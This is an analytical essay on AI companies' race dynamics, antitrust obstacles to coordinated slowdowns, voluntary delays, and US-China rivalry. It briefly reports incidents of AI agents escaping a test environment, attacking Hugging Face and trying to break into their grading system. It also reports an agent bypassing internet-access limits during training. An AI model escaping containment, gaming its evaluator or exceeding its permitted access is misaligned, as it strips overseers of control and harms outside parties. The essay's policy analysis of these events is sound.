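Few companies have promised anything like this, but OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival qualifies. Its founders distrusted Google in 2015, and two of them distrusted Musk in 2017. Anthropic is also an unlikely candidate, because its founders left OpenAI over disagreements about its direction. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted AI as capable as all humans within two years. That comes close to the charter's example if he was talking about his own company and was right, but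 OpenAI kept competing with Anthropic. The charter also offers OpenAI's shareholders nothing if the company stops competing, so they would have good reason to argue that the rival doesn't qualify.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, has described a fictional AI company, Magma, that reduces the pressure to race by making agreements with other developers. These could range from sharing information to a merger. Other companies might own shares in Magma, which would give them a reason to help it. Magma could then spend more time on safety without worrying that a careless rival was about to overtake it.

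In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the benefit of a merger depends on which teams merge. With five teams and an enmity of 1, the average chance of disaster is 83 percent. If the top two merge, and the merged team is only as capable as the better of them, its average lead over the next team doubles and the chance of disaster falls to 67 percent. If the bottom two merge, the chance of disaster stays the same because the leader is no further ahead of the second team.

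A deal between the two leading companies would help most, but it is also the hardest to make, because they are the most likely to expect to win alone and a merger between them would attract the most attention from competition regulators. A merger would also put more power in fewer hands, which OpenAI's founders said they wanted to avoid. According to press reports, OpenAI's board discussed a merger with Anthropic in November 2023, after dismissing Altman, but the companies did not merge.

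### Those outside the deal

These proposals affect only the companies that join, and a truce makes it more attractive for others to compete. Suppose a newcomer enters the contest for a prize of 100, and the two existing companies keep their spending where it was. If they are racing and spend 25 each, the newcomer does best by spending about 21 and can expect a profit of about 9. If they have swapped a quarter of their shares and spend 16.7 each, the newcomer does best by spending about 24 and can expect a profit of about 18. A newcomer that had to pay 12 to get started would therefore stay out if the two were racing but enter if they had a truce.

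Meituan did much the same in Shanghai. In AI, the newcomers could include Chinese companies such as Moonshot and the developers of open models, which are only about four months behind the best closed ones. These companies aren't bound by American contracts, so if the leaders slowed down for more than four months, the newcomers would have time to catch up. If the leaders then rushed to make up the lost time, the truce would have gained little time for safety work.

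### The law against agreeing to slow down

The US Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between companies "in restraint of trade", which courts have read to mean unreasonable restraints. Some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, are illegal per se, meaning that a court does not ask whether they did any good. Courts judge other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

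A promise to develop AI more slowly could count as a limit on output. The law firm Holland & Knight advises that the choice of test would probably decide the case, since a safety argument is unlikely to save an agreement that a court sees as a plain restriction on output. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from a society of professional engineers, which had defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

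Companies have more freedom to work together on safety than to agree on how fast to develop AI. Holland & Knight contrast an agreement to slow down together with one to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. A 1984 law, now called the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, protects joint research by guaranteeing that courts judge it under the rule of reason. If the companies notify the government of their project, private plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses, not triple that amount. These protections don't help companies that want to agree to do less research.

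The government's guidance on such cooperation is thin. AI Central reported that the government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them, although it had asked for public comments. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a 2014 policy statement offers reassurance to companies that share technical information about cyberattacks, but it doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or release dates. Companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a specific plan, but a favourable answer would not stop customers from suing.

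In an essay published on September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei addressed this problem by calling for pacing, which means slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up. He proposed three steps. First, companies would let independent evaluators work inside them, which each company can do without asking its rivals. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common limits. A model that gained a certain ability, such as breaking into computer systems unaided, would have to pass safety tests before further development. The limits might also cover computing power or the use of AI to improve AI. Finally, the limits would extend to other countries, with inspections.

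Competition law is an obstacle to the common limits. Holland & Knight report that Amodei suggested in a footnote coordinating "with government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". He also wrote that the government need not take part in the companies' discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. A waiver for conversations is a smaller request than one for binding limits, but AI companies have also approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

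On September 18, six days after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (now called SpaceXAI) in a federal court in northern California, seeking to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They argue that the companies made an illegal agreement on the day of the essay, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported it, and that a slowdown makes subscriptions worth less. They trace the coordination back to July, when senior employees of several companies signed a statement about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone, according to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*. The plaintiffs don't object to a company choosing on its own to slow down.

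The plaintiffs still have to prove that there was an agreement. Several chief executives praising the same essay is some evidence of one, but US courts usually require more than similar behaviour to infer a conspiracy. The plaintiffs would also have to show that a slowdown happened and harmed subscribers.

No court has ruled on the allegations. Koenig (2026) reported in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* that SpaceXAI tried to separate the claims against it from the rest and to invoke arbitration, a private procedure outside the courts, and that the plaintiffs opposed both moves in October. A judge has since refused to separate the claims, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026) in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, so the four companies remain in the case together.

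Musk's AI company has to deny colluding with OpenAI in one court while accusing it of unfair competition in another. In Texas, it and X Corp are suing OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI's deal to put ChatGPT into Apple's iPhone software shuts out rival chatbots. OpenAI replies that the deal is not exclusive. Apple settled in September, and a jury trial is due to begin on March 15, 2027, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026).

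### Is pacing a cartel?

A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to limit competition so they can earn more. If two companies in the simple contest agree to spend 10 each instead of 25, each still has an even chance of winning 100, and their joint expected profit rises from 50 to 80. The gain is the same whether they agree out of greed or fear of a disaster. A slowdown would also let companies earn money from each model for longer before a better one replaced it, which matters to a company like Anthropic that earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old.

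Critics think the companies know this. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". According to Mondaq, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that asking for regulation and an antitrust exemption together "sure sounds like moat-digging". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only rich, established companies could afford to comply with the rules Amodei wants. It also questions the independence of his preferred evaluators. METR, an evaluation group he has suggested, gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, and Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as another evaluator.

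Officials from both parties doubt that the companies need an antitrust exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that the law already allows genuine cooperation on safety. Stanley Woodward, who runs it now, offered a meeting to any frontier company with a concern. Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. But the officials' assurances apply much more clearly to sharing test results than to agreeing to train smaller models.

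The companies' defenders can point out that price-fixers do not normally invite outside evaluators to monitor them. An agreement on the pace of research could also leave each company free to set its own prices. If racing is as dangerous as in Gan's main case, where a common limit cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 6 percent, subscribers would gain far more from a slowdown than they would lose. A court applying the rule of reason might still give that gain little weight, because it would be looking for benefits to competition rather than to the world.

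If a private agreement leaves out newcomers and open models, they catch up, and the companies that slowed down lose their lead without making anyone much safer. If it includes them, or if the companies persuade the government to impose it on them, it looks like the moat that Ferguson described. Amodei proposes regulating every frontier company in the country, including those that would not volunteer. US courts generally allow competitors to lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition, so the companies need no waiver to ask for this. Regulators could make the rules less of a moat by applying them only above a high level of computing power, which would exempt small developers, and by choosing and paying the evaluators themselves.

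## Have AI companies slowed down when they could have?

A company can slow down by itself without a waiver. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each held back models and postponed training, for between two weeks and four months, while their leaders called on the whole industry to slow down. If the abundance argument influences AI companies, someone at one of them would probably have given it as a reason for slowing down.

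### A promise dropped and a model held back

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions the company takes as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic had promised in the policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but the third version, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

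Whether Anthropic would pause now depends on how close its competitors are as well as on how dangerous its AI model is. Similarly, in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. The prospect of great wealth did not preserve Anthropic's earlier promise to pause. The company's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter alone.

Anthropic had a lead at the time and gave up some of it by holding back its Mythos model. It did so alone, because the model could have helped hackers disrupt banks and critical infrastructure, a danger Amodei described in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, he wrote on X in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

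In June Anthropic also offered to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a closed environment where the company was testing them. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and tried to break into the system that was grading their work. Holland & Knight calls the incident the first verifiable case of a major AI company losing control of its own model during a structured test.

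OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The pause applied to models that OpenAI meant to release, and covered reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. The company wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until August 28. Six days later, it began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, to selected customers.

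On September 20 an agent in a training run got around the limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). On September 28 OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to balance what the model could do against its unauthorised behaviour.

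These were again decisions by one company, OpenAI, which gave danger as the reason each time. But its agents had broken into another company's systems, so it also had to consider its reputation and possible lawsuits. It is hard to say how cautious it would have been if nobody had noticed.

Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, listed other explanations that cynics might offer for the August slowdown. The companies might want to keep newcomers out or cut their spending before going public, or they might have run out of computing power. Saving money is a weak explanation because the companies must pay for much of their computing power whether they use it or not. A shortage is more plausible, but it would not explain why OpenAI shelved a model it had already trained.

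OpenAI later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". The shortfall in its revenue that November fits the claim, although the poor reception of GPT-6.2 probably contributed too.

### Calls to slow down together

The public campaign for a joint slowdown began in July with *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by senior employees about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The same month, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry body to set standards and test frontier models, and other AI leaders endorsed the proposal. But Siegler noted in August that there were no formal agreements to slow down.

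On September 12 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, took up the employees' phrase and gave two reasons for acting now. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack, which made him worry that a more capable swarm of agents might take over much of the internet within six to 12 months and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but argued that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

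He committed Anthropic to only the first of his three steps, which was to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. The other two depended on other companies and governments.

The other chief executives replied quickly:

- Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need for pacing and promised to admit evaluators too.
- Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". He added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.
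- Hassabis endorsed the essay, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*.
- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

Only Altman promised to do anything, and his promise covered the step that requires the least sacrifice. Musk's version of pacing would not slow the race in research. It could make the race more dangerous, because companies would be using models that the public had never seen to build the next ones. Zuckerberg's position was consistent with his view a year earlier that moving too slowly was the greater risk.

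### What the companies did next

Ten days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. It then released Sonnet 5.5 on September 28, Haiku 5.5 on October 7 and two more powerful models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). These releases show that any slowdown was too small for customers to see, but they don't prove hypocrisy, because Amodei had said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

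Anthropic and OpenAI only partly kept their promise about evaluators. Amodei reported in November that evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz credited both companies with letting evaluators in but wrote that neither had given them the full access it promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. Restricted access weakens the part of the plan meant to let companies check on one another, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model a safe pace depends on those checks.

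Mowshowitz found no promise in the prospectus Anthropic filed on October 26 to pace its development unilaterally, beyond admitting evaluators. He also thought Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, to sound like a normal business. But Tech Trenches reported that Anthropic disclosed in the same filing that it had recently postponed pretraining a new model for more than a month. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model, in which it learns general abilities from a huge body of data.

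Most people first heard of this delay on November 30, from *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic had moved pretraining of its next frontier Claude model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. The company was also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work from teams that make models more capable, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

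Anthropic adopted two other restrictions:

- It will not use a new model that advances the frontier for research on more capable models until 14 days after training, although safety research is exempt.
- It has put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse.

Both have limits. Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work. A company that withholds a model from customers can still use it internally once the 14 days are over, as a leader trying to pull ahead of its rivals would.

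Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is short compared with the 51-month delay under the most profitable common limit in Gan's model. Smaller experiments continued during Anthropic's delay, so the company will recover some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

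Hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Greg Brockman. They proposed limits on how far AI's abilities may exceed people's. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold, and the limits could change as safety methods improved. The first threshold would depend mainly on whether people could still monitor the models.

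### Did anyone say there was enough for everyone?

Amodei expects abundance. His September essay opens with the hope that AI will cure most major diseases within five to 10 years and "create a world of abundance and empowerment". But he uses this as a reason to build AI, not for rivals to relax. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, so he sees harm in every year of delay. The greater the benefits he expects, the more harm he sees in slowing down, which is the opposite of the effect Drexler hoped abundance would have.

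In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei worried that AI could bring extremely fast growth along with extreme inequality. He proposed that governments tax the gains and support people who lost their jobs. He also wanted binding safety rules for all frontier companies, but did not suggest that any would race less because the market would be so large.

OpenAI came closest to the abundance argument in its November essay, where Altman and Brockman wrote that many companies can succeed and that competition gives people choice and helps prevent anyone from gaining too much power. But they used the idea that many companies can succeed to defend competition, and based their case for limits on the need for human control. Altman had made a similar point on September 14, when he warned that AI could go very badly if people lost control of it or if power became concentrated in one person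 or company, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026).

The companies that seem most willing to settle for a share are not leading the race. Siegler reported that the chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon had both said publicly that they could accept others leading at the frontier. That is close to how Drexler expects actor A to behave, and it is easier for these companies because both own part of OpenAI and Anthropic. But neither has given up building its own models, and Siegler pointed out that it is easy for a company to say it doesn't mind being behind when it already is.

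Reputation was part of the reason for restraint. Amodei is open about this and calls it a "race to the top". When new recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Something similar sometimes happens with customers and the press. If he is right, a company can gain from being careful even when its rivals are not, so restraint would put it at less of a disadvantage than the race models assume.

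Investors did not punish Anthropic for the delay. Its shares rose about 7 percent on November 30, although MSCI was adding the company to its share indexes that day, so many funds had to buy the stock. Tech Trenches concluded that investors did not see the six-week delay as a cost.

### Waiting for the others, or protecting a lead?

Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company would want that reassurance before slowing down whether it feared being overtaken or wanted to preserve its lead.

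The companies' statements mostly support the first interpretation. OpenAI wrote that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, and that shared standards would keep the more cautious companies from losing out. Anthropic's June offer also depended on its rivals. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei presents embedded evaluators as the way to check that everyone keeps their promises, and he expects voluntary standards to work better with these evaluators. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies would behave this way between the two cut-offs.

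Both companies did slow down alone, which fits this reading less neatly. These delays count against the most cynical account, since a company interested only in its lead would have no reason to give up part of it for Mythos or to shelve a finished model. But the voluntary delays were short, and OpenAI's followed failures it could hardly ignore.

Critics question the motives of the companies asking for a slowdown. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, argued that "frontier" in Amodei's essay works like a moat, and noted that the essay's timing suited Anthropic well. The company had already confidentially submitted a draft of its prospectus, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic dominate the frontier and that others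 will struggle to catch up. If so, the strongest supporters of a slowdown were the two companies with the most to gain from keeping the current ranking, while Zuckerberg, whose company trails them, saw no need to slow down. But Musk agreed with Amodei even though his company, xAI, also trails them.

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz discusses a critic's list of Anthropic's less cautious decisions. The list includes deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a comment after the White House Accord that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions, such as strictly filtering biological information, delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these cost Anthropic a great deal, but thinks it had little choice in several cases. Amodei has since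 written that a company can raise the industry's safety standards without being in the lead, though less effectively.

The details of Amodei's proposals are better evidence than the timing, because some of them would hurt a runaway leader. He wants Congress to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next. In the earlier example, each generation of AI takes half as long to build as the last, and a rival is six months behind. With the wait, the rival would still be six months behind, but the leader could complete only a few generations in that time.

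| Wait before a new model may help build the next | Most generations by which the rival can fall behind |
|---|---|
| None | No limit |
| 14 days (Anthropic's own rule) | About 13 |
| 60 days | 3 |
| 90 days | 2 |

A company that expected to win everything through self-improvement would be giving up a great deal by supporting the 90-day rule. A company that expected to stay ahead in an ordinary market would give up little, and it would no longer have to fear a rival pulling away. The rule Anthropic has adopted for itself is so short that it would hardly restrain a leader at all. (The real limits would be looser than these, since a company could keep working with its older models during the wait.)

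Anthropic may also want a lead so that it can use it for safety. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a LessWrong post published the day before Amodei's second essay, CA23 (2026) argues that the company's conduct reveals a plan to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month by then. The delay to Mythos fits this plan, as does the February policy, which leaves Anthropic free not to pause when it has no lead. On this view, protecting the lead and caring about safety are the same motive, at least until the time comes to use the lead.

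There is little evidence for choosing between these explanations. The record covers less than a year, the voluntary delays come mainly from two companies, and the public hears only about delays that companies choose to announce. Tech Trenches pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. It still believes the company moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk.

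The cases provide even less evidence about how the expected value of AI affects companies' willingness to slow down. Throughout 2026, everyone involved expected AI to be enormously valuable, so there is no comparison group of companies with modest expectations. No company has yet had to make the most important choice, between slowing down and taking a lead it thought would be permanent.

January 2027 could be a harder test than anything in 2026. Amodei has promised to extend Anthropic's delay if he is not satisfied with its security by then, and Google says its newest Gemini model already ranks first on an index of coding agents. If Anthropic postponed training again while a rival was pulling ahead, it would be hard to explain the decision by a wish to protect its lead or a need for assurance.

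## How does rivalry between states affect rivalry between companies?

If the leading American companies slowed down together, Chinese companies could still carry on. American companies use this possibility to argue against restrictions, and the US government uses it to justify not imposing them. Rivalry between the two countries can therefore keep companies racing even when they would rather slow down.

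### Companies as national assets

When Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress in 2018, a photographer took a picture of his notes. If a senator suggested breaking up Facebook, he planned to reply that American technology companies were a key asset for the country and that a break-up would strengthen Chinese ones. AI companies have made similar arguments since. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could train on any data while American companies could not rely on fair use of copyrighted work. It also asked for protection from US states' AI laws.

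The argument may be true even though it suits the companies. Chinese developers make several of the best open models, which are only months behind the best closed ones. In early 2025, Dario Amodei urged the US government to keep advanced chips from China. He argued that if only the US and its allies had the most capable AI, they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI can help build better AI.

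US officials also see AI companies as part of the country's defences. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American AI labs to stay ahead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In October, President Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the head of US intelligence, to make sure America keeps leading the world in AI, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

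Government support can make a race more wasteful. In the simple contest, two companies competing for a prize of 100 spend 25 each. If one is American and the other Chinese, and each government pays half of its company's costs, each company spends 50 and still has an even chance of winning. Neither government can easily stop paying, because if only one did, its company would spend 22 against the other's 44 and win only one time in three.

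Raising a foreign rival's costs, by contrast, can make the race more one-sided but less intense. Suppose neither government pays a subsidy, but US export restrictions double what computing power costs the Chinese company. It then buys about 11 units instead of 25, and the American company buys 22. The race stays less intense at least until the Chinese company finds another source of chips. Bessent said China was ordering few of the best chips it could buy under licence because it was trying to build its own, and that it was probably many years behind.

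### When a lead becomes permanent

How much a government should fear a foreign lead depends on whether the lead would last. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, models this with two blocs, a leader and a follower, each of which can be a single country. The leader may be ahead in AI quality, in how widely its economy uses AI, and in hardware for running AI. Some versions of the model add a gap in other capital.

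Each gap can widen the others. Better AI is worth using more widely, and wider use gives developers experience and data that help them improve it. Higher income pays for more chips and data centres, which let the leader use more AI. Meanwhile, the follower narrows the gaps by copying the leader and making its own investments.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the leader is 10 points ahead in both quality and use, and the follower closes a fifth of each gap every year. If each gap also adds a tenth of its size to the other, both shrink from 10 to 9 and then to 8.1, and the follower gradually catches up. If each adds three tenths of its size to the other, both grow from 10 to 11 and then to 12.1, and they keep growing. They grow only because each adds to the other. If wider use did not improve the AI, the quality gap would shrink by a fifth every year.

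Sytsma calls a lead that keeps growing in this way a decisive economic advantage. He ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions. In some, copying and slow investment wore down the early lead, while in others even a modest lead grew until the leader was far richer than the follower. Recursive self-improvement was enough to produce a permanent lead, but ordinary use and reinvestment could also produce one. A government that doubts AI will ever improve itself may therefore still worry about falling behind.

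A shortage of chips at first holds the leader back by limiting how much AI it can use. But if the leader uses its extra income to add capacity faster than the follower can invest, the shortage starts to hold back the follower.

Sytsma also found that a follower gains much more by acting early. Suppose that, in the growing case above, a special effort by the follower takes 2 points a year off each gap. When the gaps are 10 points, they grow by 1 point a year, so the effort closes them. When they are 30 points, they grow by 3 points a year, and the same effort only slows their growth. In the simulations, a follower could delay or prevent a lead that rested on use and investment, but could do little about self-improving AI once it was well under way.

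### A share that might not stay a share

This makes a government less willing to settle. In Drexler's example, a state that is sure of half of a 1,000-fold larger total should bid for 90 percent only if the chance of failure is below 8 percent. Suppose instead that the state expects the winner to end up 100 times as rich as the runner-up. Second place would still make it about 20 times as rich as it is today. But if a failed bid would leave it with only what it has now, it should race unless the chance of failure is above 61 percent. If a failed bid would leave it no worse off than accepting second place, it should race whatever the odds.

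The state in this calculation races because leading would make it far richer than following would, not because it envies its rival or wants power over it. A government that would accept half might therefore refuse if it expected its half to shrink every year.

Sytsma's model is a poor guide to how fast a country should go, because it assumes that AI works reliably and that nobody loses control of it. It also assumes that AI can replace people in every kind of work, although an appendix shows that a permanent lead remains possible without this assumption. A government that relied on the model alone would consider the danger of falling behind but not the danger of rushing. Sytsma does not claim to know whether the gaps between countries will widen or narrow. He recommends watching how quickly economies put AI to use, how heavily they invest in hardware, and how much developers learn from its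 use.

All three depend largely on companies. A government that wanted to protect its lead would have reason to want its companies to develop and sell AI quickly, so it might dislike a delayed release almost as much as delayed research.

### One project instead of several

Governments could merge Western companies' AGI work into one project. According to Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a tentative research note, this would probably reduce racing within the West, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project might still compete, and regulation could slow companies that stay separate. Competition also sometimes encourages safety, for example when companies scrutinise each other's systems or publish safety research to look more responsible.

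Merging the American AI companies into a single project could lengthen or shorten the US lead over China. Pooling their computing power might speed up American development, and a larger lead would give the US more time to slow down later, when AI became most dangerous. But China might pool its own resources in response. A single project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might try to hold it back, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. If politicians justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would find it harder to pause at the most dangerous point, even with a longer lead.

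In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the leader can be only as careful as its most threatening rival allows, so merging with that rival could let it be more careful. Suppose that a Western company has a head start of 0.05 over a domestic rival, with an enmity of 0.5, and a head start of 0.3 over a Chinese project, with an enmity of 1. The domestic rival limits the leader's safety level to 0.1, so the chance of disaster is 90 percent. If the two Western companies merge, only the Chinese project limits the leader's safety level, which can rise to 0.3, and the chance of disaster falls to 70 percent. But if China responds by pooling its resources and cuts the gap to 0.1, the chance of disaster returns to 90 percent.

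Forethought's best guess is that a merger into one project would intensify the race with China and do more harm than good, though it considers the question very unclear. Its main objection is that a single project would concentrate power. The project would have no Western competitor with the expertise to expose wrongdoing, and less reason to sell its best AI to anyone else. Its managers might ignore checks on them once they had enough power. OpenAI's founders had similar fears about Google and later about Musk.

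### Who can bind whom

A government can slow companies more easily by passing a law that covers all of them than by merging them. An American law could bind OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, as well as any newcomer, whether or not they wanted it. The companies would need no exemption from competition law, and courts would enforce the rules. No authority can bind the US and China in this way, and either government can break or withdraw from a treaty it has signed.

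It therefore matters whether the abundance argument persuades states or only companies. If the American and Chinese governments believed there would be enough for both, and trusted each other to share it, they could limit companies whose founders still wanted to win everything, without having to persuade each founder and investor. The common limit in Gan's model would work the same way, because the companies do not have to agree with the reasons for it.

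Persuading only the companies would achieve less, because a government that still feared falling behind could give contracts and computing power to whichever company kept going, or penalise those that held back. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a government can penalise a company for restraint, although that dispute was about how the government could use the company's AI, not how fast the company developed it.

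Governments have restrained an industry by treaty before. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to cut production of CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest producer, had resisted rules that applied only to American companies, but in 1986 it supported international limits. The treaty put similar rules on producers in every member country and restricted trade with non-members. But manufacturers could expect to sell substitutes, and no government thought that making more CFCs would decide the balance of power.

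Relying on governments to restrain AI companies has its own dangers. Officials who can decide what every company may build have some of the control that founders want, and they may be as reluctant as founders to give it up. Companies can also lobby against the laws that would bind them.

### What Washington asked of the companies

The US government could have imposed such limits in the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and several chief executives had called for pacing. On September 29 Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is named for Trump's preferred term for AI. Under the one-page accord, each company will monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and appoint an independent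 board committee to oversee all this.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord is not a law, and it names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted. Amodei called it only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

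Getting the companies to sign was an achievement, since xAI was suing OpenAI at the time. The government had brought together companies that could not safely have agreed among themselves to slow down. But the accord sets no limit on how fast they develop AI, so it does not slow the race.

Officials met the companies on December 3 to set deadlines. Each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by the end of December, and to have minimum standards for its controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the January date. These promises may come to matter in court even without a law. *What's In A Name?* (2026), a note from the law firm Arnold & Porter, points out that voluntary commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct,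 even for companies that did not sign.

### What the US and China have agreed

The two governments have also begun to cooperate on AI. They held their first dialogue on it during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, they agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents and to hold another round of dialogue in November, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's udn, gave the date as November 27.

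Before that round, Bessent said he expected the countries to share their methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Xi also said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

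These agreements could prevent an accident or misunderstanding from starting a war. They could also make a later agreement on pace easier, since each side would know something about how the other tests its models. But neither country has agreed to slow down, and Bessent said the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition". Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

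China has talked more than the US about sharing the benefits of AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI and warned that the technology could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Sharing is easier to favour when someone else is ahead, as with Microsoft and Amazon.

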